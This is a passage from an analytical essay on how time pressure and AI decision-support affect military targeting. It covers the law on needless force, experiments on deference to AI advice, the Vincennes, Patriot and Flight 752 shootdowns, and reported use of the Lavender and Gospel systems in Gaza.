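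It is much less clear that the law forbids needless force in general. Suppose a plane bombs enemy soldiers asleep in a remote barracks on the last night of a war their side has already lost. No civilians are nearby, and the deaths have no effect on the war. In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC argued that force against lawful human targets must not exceed what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. Critics, including the former Pentagon lawyer W. Hays Parks, denied that this was existing law. On the traditional view, soldiers who have not surrendered and are not out of action remain lawful targets even when killing them serves no military purpose.

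A building counts as a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage, so bombing an office block for no purpose is unlawful even if the law sets no general limit on needless force. The dispute over whether such a limit exists mainly affects enemy soldiers, and critics of fast targeting don't need to win it to object to avoidable harm to civilians. But they cannot infer from a strike's military uselessness alone that someone had a legal duty to stop it, because Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches of the law, and bad tactics are not necessarily a breach.

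The duty to cancel is also narrower than the duty to minimise civilian harm, because it does not cover harm that is avoidable but not excessive. Suppose the crew learns at 10.57 that the children next door will go home at two. If the expected harm is not excessive, the cancellation clause does not require the crew to divert the bomb. The duty of constant care might, though it is much vaguer. The specific duty to choose a better hour belonged to the planners and the approving officers, and the approving officers had about a minute for each target. If they used that minute only to confirm that the command post was there, nobody later in the process had a clear duty to ask when the children would leave.

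## What experiments show about checking a machine's advice under time pressure

The officers in the office-block example had about a minute to approve each target. Critics of fast targeting assume that such officers defer to the software and would catch more of its mistakes if they had longer. To test this directly, researchers would have to give similar people the same advice and vary only the time they have to consider it. Several recent military experiments instead measured how often people follow wrong advice, which is easier to test.

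### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young civilians from nine countries who had attended university. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds. In most of them, they gave an answer, received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

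In the easier rounds, the picture had enough detail to identify wrong advice. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent. The unadjusted figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower mainly because they are shares of all the rounds counted, including those in which the AI was right.

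The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as having "extensive testing and training" as for one described as still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets responded similarly to AI and human advisers. Some of what looks like deference to machines may therefore be deference to any adviser presented as qualified, which would also affect a staff working without AI.

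Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds, and they treat this as a sign that people distrust algorithms too much. The figure is probably too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals are about as large as one would expect for all the easier rounds with AI advice. If they did count all of those rounds, many of the supposed rejections were cases in which the person gave the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed.

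It is also unclear why the cadets did better. The civilians took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, who could have scored 50 per cent by guessing. Kahn and colleagues think military training and education about AI probably helped, but acknowledge they can't prove it.

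The civilians were part of a larger experiment with about 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had already analysed in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people who knew a little more and 16 per cent for those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make reviewers trust AI advice more than they would with no course.

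### A robot that disagreed at random

People deferred much more in two simulated drone-strike experiments that Holbrook, Holman and colleagues reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). The first had 135 participants from a university and the second had 423 online. Participants saw eight pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

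When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answers 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. The robot had told them it could make mistakes. A machine that displayed its answer in a plain text box changed people's minds almost as often as a talking humanoid.

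These rates aren't directly comparable with the 23 per cent in the aircraft study, which includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with people and they had no reason to switch. People in that study who doubted the advice could also look at the aircraft's wings again, whereas the drone pilots had only their memory of a symbol that had vanished. The pilots were unsure of their answers, thought the robot was better at the task than they were, and weren't told when it was wrong. Following it was therefore more reasonable than it looks to someone who knows that its answers were random.

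Participants could take as long as they liked over the final picture, so haste does not explain why they gave in. More time probably would not have helped them much, because they had nothing to check. A reviewer who sees only the software's score for a warehouse is in a similar position.

People seem less willing to defer on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study from November 2025, participants received advice on military ethical decisions from a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following it blindly. That is mildly reassuring, although few people would describe themselves as following anything blindly. An officer might refuse to let software decide how many deaths are acceptable but still trust its report that a building is empty.

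### Seven seconds or ten

The two aircraft studies gave people either ten or seven seconds, but they do not isolate the effect of time pressure. Horowitz and Kahn found that people were between three and four percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder, seven-second rounds. Those rounds also hid one of the aircraft's three features completely and always came after the easier ones, so the increase could come from the shorter deadline, the missing feature, tiredness or some mixture of these. Accepting advice is also more sensible when part of the aircraft is hidden.

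Horowitz and Kahn concentrate on knowledge and trust, and did not set out to measure the effect of time. They regard earlier research as having established that time limits increase automation bias. They describe the limit in their experiment as time to identify the aircraft, so it may not have hurried participants when they decided whether to accept the advice. The comparison of cadets and civilians provides even less evidence about time pressure, because its main results come only from the easier rounds.

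In an experiment published in 2024, Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues varied the time pressure on people solving logic puzzles with different kinds of help from an AI. Time pressure changed how people used the help and made some kinds more useful relative to others. People who tended to rely on the AI too much also used the help differently from everyone else. Logic puzzles are very different from targeting, but the study suggests that the effect of a deadline depends on the person and on how the software presents its advice.

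Hurried people can be expected to make more mistakes because someone who decides sooner has usually gathered less evidence. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. Suppose the file on the warehouse contains ten documents, each takes two minutes to read, and one is an invoice for flour. A reviewer with 20 minutes will read the invoice. If she has four minutes and picks documents at random, she has a one in five chance of reading it.

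Software can change this trade-off in either direction. Four minutes are plenty if it puts the invoice at the top of the file, but even 20 minutes won't be enough if it leaves the invoice out. An experiment that varies only the deadline would therefore give different results for different software.

Deferring more when time is short can be the best policy. If a hurried reviewer would be right 60 per cent of the time alone and the software is right 90 per cent of the time, she will make fewer mistakes by always following it. But she will catch none of its errors, so her review will make no one safer. An experiment on review should therefore measure how many of the software's mistakes people catch, as well as how often the final answer is right.

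### Battle plans in seconds

Some of the most favourable results for AI come from the US Air Force's DASH trials of 2025, in which software companies built planning tools and tested them against military staff. Both had to work out, for example, how to strike a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons available. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports on the first two trials. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, covers the third, which included staff from Canada and Britain.

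| Trial | People without AI | AI tools | Quality of the AI plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Not given | About seven times as fast as people | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Similar to people's in the official account, though a general reported subtle errors |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans viable | Under a minute | 97% viable for the best tool |

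Robert Claude, a general, said after the DASH 2 experiment that not all of the machines' plans would have worked. Their mistakes included choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, which takes more expertise to spot than an obvious blunder. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts could be true, since people's plans also contained errors.

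The 97 per cent in DASH 3 comes from the best of several tools, in a contest that suited the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the trials, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately put people under a lot of stress and gave them an hour to solve unfamiliar problems. Both sides received about 20 pages of background material. The people forgot or misremembered some of it, while the company behind the best tool had reformatted all of it for its software beforehand. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

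Even so, the result supports part of the defenders' case. Wars also produce unfamiliar problems and tired staff, and more than half of the plans people made on their own were not viable. Software that can draw on every page of the briefing could help such staff. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told the Air Force that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and gave her a good starting point. In May 2026 the Air Force held a two-week follow-up called MASH. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that Ohlund again described much faster decisions, although the data analysis was still under way.

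The DASH results are about making plans, while critics mostly worry about checking them. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A commander would have time to review only a few of the roughly 300 solutions to each problem, and software would probably choose which ones. A plan could also count as "viable and tactically valid" and still endanger civilians, because that phrase describes whether the plan would work.

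### Rare mistakes and crowded screens

Someone checking the best DASH 3 tool's plans would come across about three bad ones in every hundred. People tend to overlook things they rarely find. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched for tools in simulated airport baggage scans. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the scans contained one, and 30 per cent when only one scan in a hundred did. People who expect to find nothing stop looking sooner. In later experiments, people made fewer of these mistakes when they could correct an answer they had just given, but they still missed many rare objects in complicated images.

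Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Attention also fades during a long watch. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they began to miss more of them within about half an hour.

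More accurate software can still reduce the number of unlawful nominations that get past reviewers, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that reviewers miss unlawful nominations at the same rates as people missed tools in the baggage images. If half of 1,000 nominations are unlawful, reviewers miss 35 of the 500. If only one in a hundred is unlawful, they miss three of the ten. That gain would disappear if the force handled twelve times as many nominations with the more accurate software.

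The number of things one person supervises also matters. In a 2007 study, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, and Stephanie Guerlain tested 42 Navy personnel on a missile simulator. Each participant monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets. Participants with 16 missiles performed markedly worse and were less aware of what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. People may be able to manage more missiles with newer software that needs less attention for each one.

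Queues help to explain why performance can fall so suddenly. If problems arise at random and the time each one takes also varies at random, a standard formula gives the average wait before an operator turns to a new one:

average wait = average handling time × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

Suppose each missile needs a minute of attention every 20 minutes on average. An operator with eight missiles is busy 40 per cent of the time, and a new problem waits 40 seconds. With 12 missiles it waits 90 seconds, and with 16 it waits four minutes, six times as long as with eight. In the office-block example, headquarters had 160 seconds to stop the bomb and needed 90 to act, so the message could wait at most 70 seconds. On these figures, an operator with eight missiles would usually have got to the message in time, but one with 16 usually would not.

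### How far students can stand in for targeting staff

In their first study, Horowitz and Kahn thought ordinary adults could stand in for the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft, because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to perform differently. Their later study with Samotin found that cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of a similar age. Results from the public may therefore overstate how often trained staff defer to a machine.

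The cadets also differ from targeting staff. They were about 23 years old on average and taking an introductory course in international relations. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, which took most of them about 12 minutes. A targeting analyst may work a 12-hour shift under a superior who wants more targets, after months of using software that has usually been right. That experience could help her spot the software's typical mistakes faster, or it could lead her to stop looking for them.

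In both the aircraft and the drone studies, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which probably made them more independent. Someone reviewing a target nomination usually sees the software's suggestion first and may never form a separate opinion. The ICRC warns that people are especially likely to over-rely on an output that fits their expectations. Seeing the suggestion first can shape those expectations.

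The simulations also leave out much of what protects civilians in a real targeting cycle. An analyst with doubts can call a colleague, ask for new pictures or refer the case to a lawyer, and she knows that real people may die. But the experiments also asked simple questions with definite answers. Participants did not have to judge whether a warehouse was still in military use, or whether the expected deaths were excessive. The studies are good evidence that people often accept wrong advice when they are unsure of themselves, but the percentages would be a poor forecast of how often this happens in any particular headquarters.

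### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would use working targeting staff and realistic files on places whose true use the researchers know. Some targets would be lawful and others unlawful, such as a food wholesaler that the software has labelled an ammunition store, with evidence of the mistake somewhere in the records. Each reviewer would have either one or 12 minutes per nomination and would work with either the software or a file that human analysts had prepared. The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to these four conditions and give every group the same nominations.

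The following invented figures show how the results could separate the main views. Each is the share of planted mistakes that reviewers approve.

| Possible result | No AI, 12 minutes | No AI, 1 minute | AI, 12 minutes | AI, 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haste does the same harm with or without AI | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Haste makes people defer to AI | 20% | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| AI makes up for haste | 20% | 40% | 5% | 15% |

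The middle row would most clearly support the critics' claim about automation bias. The top row would still count against fast review, but it would mean that a hurried staff with paper files is just as dangerous. The bottom row would support the defenders, because reviewers with AI and one minute would catch more mistakes than reviewers with 12 minutes and no AI.

The researchers would also have to count the lawful targets that reviewers reject, since someone who rejected everything would never approve a planted mistake. They could then vary how rare the mistakes are, how many nominations are waiting and how long the shift lasts. A second stage could test cancellation by having reviewers supervise several simulated strikes at once and warning them about civilians at a known time before impact. The researchers would record whether the order to stop reached the crew in time to divert the weapon.

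The rarer the mistakes, the more reviewing time the study would need. To detect a rise in missed mistakes from 20 to 30 per cent with reasonable confidence, the researchers would need reviewers in each condition to examine about 290 planted mistakes between them, and somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If one nomination in ten is wrong, each condition would require 2,900 nominations, or 580 hours of work at 12 minutes each. If one in fifty is wrong, each would require 14,500 nominations and 2,900 hours, which is 29 hours per person for a hundred reviewers, or less than four working days.

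## What air-defence accidents show about decisions made in seconds

Until someone runs such an experiment, some of the best evidence comes from air-defence crews who had seconds or minutes to stop a mistaken attack. None of their weapons used modern AI, and their automation varied. On the cruiser USS Vincennes, computers tracked aircraft while people identified them and decided to fire. The American Patriot system classified targets itself and ran largely automatically. In Iran in 2020, an operator classified the target and launched the missiles. These accidents are evidence about time and supervision, but not about how well AI chooses targets.

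### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. According to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), it had pursued them into Iranian territorial waters. The US Navy's inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), compared the crew's memories with recordings from Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system.

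| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Altitude recorded by Aegis | In the control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.47 | 47 | Just after take-off | Radar detects the aircraft |
| 6.50 | 34 | 6,160 feet | A supervisor reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 6.51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | The captain plans to fire at 20 miles, and an officer suggests it may be an airliner |
| 6.52 | 20 | 10,000 feet | The captain decides to wait |
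| 6.53 | 16 | 11,230 feet | A crew member starts reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 6.54 | 10 | 12,950 feet | The ship fires two missiles |

The F-14 report probably came from a badly aimed device for reading transponder codes. The supervisor had selected the airliner on his screen, but the device stayed pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds and could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The airliner had also left 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable. The ship radioed repeated warnings, but the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the distress frequency.

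The airliner did not descend before the missiles hit it. Fogarty suggested that the crew member who reported a descent had unconsciously made the data fit an attack he expected, or had confused distance with altitude. The captain's air-warfare officer had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the report without checking it. The captain was watching the gunboats on a large display that could not show altitude in real time.

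The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft, and the ship's captain judged that it was not a threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship and he was not in a gun battle. But his judgement shows that a crew could interpret the radar data correctly in the time available.

Fogarty, like his superiors, was an American official judging his own country's forces. He found no negligence by American personnel and held that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly near the fighting. His superiors disagreed with one another about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last false report might have been pivotal, and he censured the air-warfare officer for not checking it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that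 the correct altitude would have changed the decision, and the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew queried the aircraft's transponder, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide (summarised in Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004).

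The inquiry identified several causes. The Patriot software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded one set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder also had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. American investigators also blamed the transponder and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

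In April, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that one of the two aircraft shot down had been classified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused any damage. But Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, and in Iraq there were only those nine missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft, or fewer than one for every 20,000 flights. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, those two aircraft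 made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements.

The second figure matters more to someone deciding whether to fire, because the decision arises only after an alarm. The true share of false alarms was probably higher than 18 per cent, because that figure leaves out any that crews correctly ignored. In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot unit, described screens showing missiles that did not exist or were really American aircraft.

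### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Expecting the United States to strike back, Iran put its air defences on the highest alert but left the airspace over Tehran open. About four hours later, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from the city's international airport, killing all 176 people on board.

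The unit's crew had misaligned their equipment, by 107 degrees according to Iran's first findings (Binnie, 2020) and by 105 according to Iran's final report. The airliner was flying away from the airport, but on the operator's screen it appeared to be approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. The operator took it for a cruise missile.

The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) sets out the timeline from Iran's reports. The air-defence operator detected the aircraft less than two minutes after take-off. He tried to notify his coordination centre 23 seconds later, but the message did not get through. After another 20 seconds without a reply, he fired. The first missile exploded near the aircraft 17 seconds after launch, and he launched a second one 30 seconds after the first. An Iranian general said the operator had "10 seconds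 to decide", but in this timeline he fired 43 seconds after detecting the aircraft.

Iran's investigators blamed the misalignment, the failed communication and the operator's decision to fire without permission, as WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020) also reports. Canadian investigators accepted that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a threat, but put more blame on the authorities who had created the danger. Although Canada had lost 55 citizens and had no access to the witnesses or original evidence, its main criticism is persuasive because Iran's civil investigators had treated the military's conduct as outside their remit.

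The Canadians also pointed out that nine flights had left the airport earlier that night, four of them after 4.54, when Iran claimed the unit had moved. Each of those four should have appeared in the wrong place on the screen. If the operator had asked his superiors about them, as procedure required, somebody should have noticed the misalignment well before Flight 752 took off at 6.12.

### What another minute would have changed

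The Tornado shooting is the case where more time alone would most clearly have helped. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The summary does not include how long that would have taken, so it is unclear whether the crew could have waited long enough in the minute they had. A working transponder would have prevented the attack even if the crew had not waited, and the inquiry thought a better view of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

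The captain of the Vincennes waited while the aircraft came from 20 miles away to about 10, which took roughly a minute and a half, but the reports he received became less accurate during that time. Another minute might have helped if someone had used it to read the altitude from a console, but that takes only a few seconds. The crew needed a display that showed everyone the altitude, or a rule that an officer must confirm any report that could lead the captain to fire, and Crowe recommended both.

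Waiting would also have been risky if the aircraft had been hostile. Iran had Maverick missiles that an aircraft could launch from up to 13 miles away. The captain had already let this aircraft come closer than that.

For Flight 752, a longer wait would have helped only if the message had eventually got through or the operator had realised his equipment was misaligned. The Iranian military had far more than a minute to prevent the accident. It could have closed the airspace before firing at the bases, or checked the unit's alignment when the earlier airliners appeared in the wrong direction. Canadian investigators also asked why information about the flight had apparently not reached the operator, since the military had cleared the airliner to start its engines 17 minutes before take-off.

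Iran's rules required approval for each launch, so the operator should have held fire while he waited for permission, but he was physically able to fire without it. A rule that someone must approve an attack is a much weaker safeguard if the operator can still fire when the radio link is broken.

Expecting an attack seems to have contributed to both airliner shootdowns. American intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to the airport from which Flight 655 took off. In Tehran, according to the same Iranian general, the air-defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night. Such warnings help when an attack is coming, but they also make an ambiguous signal look more dangerous.

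The accidents show that people can trust a computer too little as well as too much. The Patriot crew trusted a computer that was wrong. On the Vincennes, the computer was right, but the officers believed colleagues whose reports contradicted it. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. Laboratory studies of deference to AI would miss mistakes like the one on the Vincennes if they measured only how often people follow wrong advice.

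### Fast weapons where there are no civilians

Armed forces also use defensive weapons that react faster than any of these crews did. Close-in weapons on ships shoot at missiles in the last moments before impact, and active protection systems on tanks intercept incoming rockets. The ICRC cites both as examples of supervised systems that let the user cancel or suspend an attack. Forces also put up barriers to keep civilians away from some autonomous weapons, and many of these weapons are fixed in place.

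A supervisor can hardly assess each shot from the fastest of these weapons, but he can decide in advance when the weapon may fire and, after a mistake, stop it before it fires again. The Vincennes had a close-in gun in automatic mode that morning, with its "hold fire" setting on. Such a setting protects people better than a supervisor who has half a second to recognise an airliner.

This kind of supervision works best when whatever triggers the weapon is almost certainly a real threat. A rocket flying at a tank has no passengers, and few harmless objects move like such a rocket. In Kuwait and over Tehran, friendly or civilian aircraft kept passing through the area the missiles covered. Patriot crews therefore needed more control over each launch. The Defense Science Board recommended this, along with safe corridors for returning aircraft.

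Defenders facing a real incoming missile can be justified in acting hastily, because the attacker sets the deadline and they may die if they miss it. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly fired missiles at the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 of its crew. The US Navy then made clear to its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In the terms used earlier, this scarcity of time is inherent, but part of the pressure can be self-imposed, as when the captain of the Vincennes divided his attention between the airliner and a fight with gunboats.

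A simple condition shows when it is worth waiting, if every life counts equally:

chance that waiting reveals a mistake × lives saved > chance that waiting lets the enemy strike × lives lost

Suppose that a radar contact has a 10 per cent chance of being an airliner with 200 people aboard, and is otherwise a missile that will kill 30 people unless the crew fires now. If it is an airliner, waiting another minute would give the crew a 50 per cent chance of recognising it. Waiting would therefore save ten lives on average but lose 27, so the crew should fire. Near a busy airport, the chance that the contact is an airliner might be 30 per cent. Waiting would then save 30 lives on average and lose 21, so the crew should wait despite the threat of a missile.

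Suppose a warehouse has a 10 per cent chance of belonging to a food wholesaler with 20 workers inside, and watching it for a day would reveal such a mistake half the time. Waiting would save one life on average. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the enemy will take shells from it that day and kill 30 people with them, waiting would lead to 0.3 deaths on average. The attacker should wait, even though fewer lives are at stake than in the airliner example.

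## What the reports from Gaza show

Many of the Israeli forces' targets in Gaza were houses, and the forces could often choose when to strike. An air-defence crew, by contrast, may have only a minute because something is flying towards it. If the people who checked the targets in Gaza ran short of time, the forces had imposed much of that pressure themselves.

The war began after Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023 and took about 240 hostages. Most of the detailed claims about AI in the bombing that followed come from unnamed Israeli officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), a report for +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, relied on six intelligence officers who had used AI to find people to kill. An edited Spanish version, *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), goes through their account step by step.

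### Three programs and the numbers attached to them

The Israeli military reportedly used a program called Where's Daddy, in addition to Gospel, which suggests buildings as targets, and Lavender, which marks people. Where's Daddy alerts officers when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the military was using a tool with this function, but could not document when or where forces used these tools, or how far they combined them with other intelligence.

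Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, has said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year, while Gospel produced 100 a day, half of which forces attacked. He was comparing whole years with a few days of war in May 2021, when staff would have worked harder even without Gospel. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites the military's figure of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days of the recent war. That is about 430 a day, compared with fewer than 150 a day in the 51-day war of 2014. The military's figure doesn't show how many of the targets came from Gospel.

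Lavender learns from the records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. It looks for similar characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to one of these groups. Human Rights Watch, drawing on a book by an Israeli intelligence commander, thinks these characteristics may include sharing a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phone or address, although people fleeing bombs also change phones and addresses.

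According to Abraham's sources, Lavender's list of suspected militants held 37,000 people at its peak. That is the number listed, not the number attacked, and it depended on the minimum score that officers required. When they lowered the minimum, the software also marked police officers and civil-defence workers. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that superiors kept demanding more targets, and that on days without enough of them his unit attacked people with lower scores.

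About two weeks into the war, staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90 per cent belonged to Hamas. The figure of 90 per cent accuracy comes from this test and is the share of Lavender's selections that were right. The army then let officers act on Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind them. If the same share held for all 37,000 people Lavender selected, about 3,700 of them did not belong to Hamas.

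The true number may well have been higher. The error rate would normally rise when officers lowered the required score. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender also said the team used civil-defence workers as examples of Hamas operatives. If the people checking the sample defined membership just as loosely, some of the 90 per cent they counted as members were civilians too.

From then on, when officers checked a suspected junior member's identity, they only had to make sure he was male, since the groups' military wings have no women. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person and did dozens a day. Sixty checks of that length would take only 20 minutes. B. presumably had other work, but an officer who did nothing else in a ten-hour day could have spent ten minutes on each person. The checks seem to have been so short mainly because the army required officers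 to check so little.

### What the military denies

The Israel Defense Forces, or IDF (2024), dispute most of this. In an article last updated on 19 October 2026, they call it "completely false" that Gospel and Lavender select targets autonomously or that forces use them to break international law. They say their rules require both the analysts' checks described earlier and a separate assessment of civilian harm for each strike. In a reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

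Many of these statements describe what the rules require, while Abraham's sources describe what officers did. Both could be true if officers ignored the rules, but the sources say that the army itself authorised them to skip the independent examination, which contradicts the military's account.

The military also told the *Guardian* that it uses no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation, cited by Human Rights Watch, in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or one based on the same technology.

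The two sides disagree less about pace. In a November 2023 statement quoted by the AI Incident Database, the military acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which tries to reconcile the two accounts, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Neither the article nor the reply to the *Guardian* gives a review time to compare with the 20 seconds.

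More testimony appeared in September 2026 in a documentary called *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, say they interviewed 24 soldiers for it, most of them intelligence officers. According to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*, officers said the system drew on thousands of hacked phones, and that the words "daddy's home" on a child's phone could be enough to trigger a strike. Abraham had already published some of the soldiers' testimony, so the film is not wholly independent confirmation of his earlier reports.

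Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, objects that these witnesses saw only part of the process and supplied intelligence and casualty estimates for decisions that other people made. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, also doubts that they had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. This objection is reasonable against claims about why commanders approved particular strikes, but much weaker against B.'s description of his own 20 seconds.

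### Which checks the army shortened or dropped

The table is based on the officers' account of strikes on suspected junior members in the first weeks of the war. The comparison with earlier wars is imperfect because, in those wars, senior commanders were the only people the army bombed in their homes.

| Stage | Earlier wars | First weeks of this war | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying the person | An officer confirmed that he was a senior member of the military wing | Software scored him, and an officer checked that he was male | Much shorter |
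| Estimating civilian harm | Staff spent a long time finding out who was in the house | Software adjusted pre-war population figures | Automated, with nobody watching the house |
| Judging proportionality | The army allowed no civilian deaths in strikes on junior members | The army allowed up to 15 or 20 for each | A fixed limit in place of individual judgement |
| Confirming that he was at home | Officers checked in real time | Officers sometimes checked again before the strike | Sometimes dropped |
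| Assessing the result | Staff found out who had died, partly from relatives' phone calls | The air force reported whether it had bombed the building | Dropped |

Schmitt defended the 20-second check by saying that it is only one in a series. But according to the officers, nobody checked again in the later steps whether the man belonged to Hamas. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Neither checking that the target was male nor counting the civilians in his house could reveal such a mistake.

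The count itself was also unreliable. As the sources describe it, the software used a formula like this:

expected civilians = residents before the war × share of the neighbourhood's residents still there

If ten people used to live in a house and half the neighbourhood had left, the software estimated that five people remained in the house. But people who flee one house often move into another. If five residents stayed and took in three families of six, the house would hold 23 civilians, over the limit of 20, but the estimate would still be five and the strike could go ahead. One source said his unit had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside. He said the army knew the model could make such errors and used it because it was faster.

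### How much of the harm came from speed

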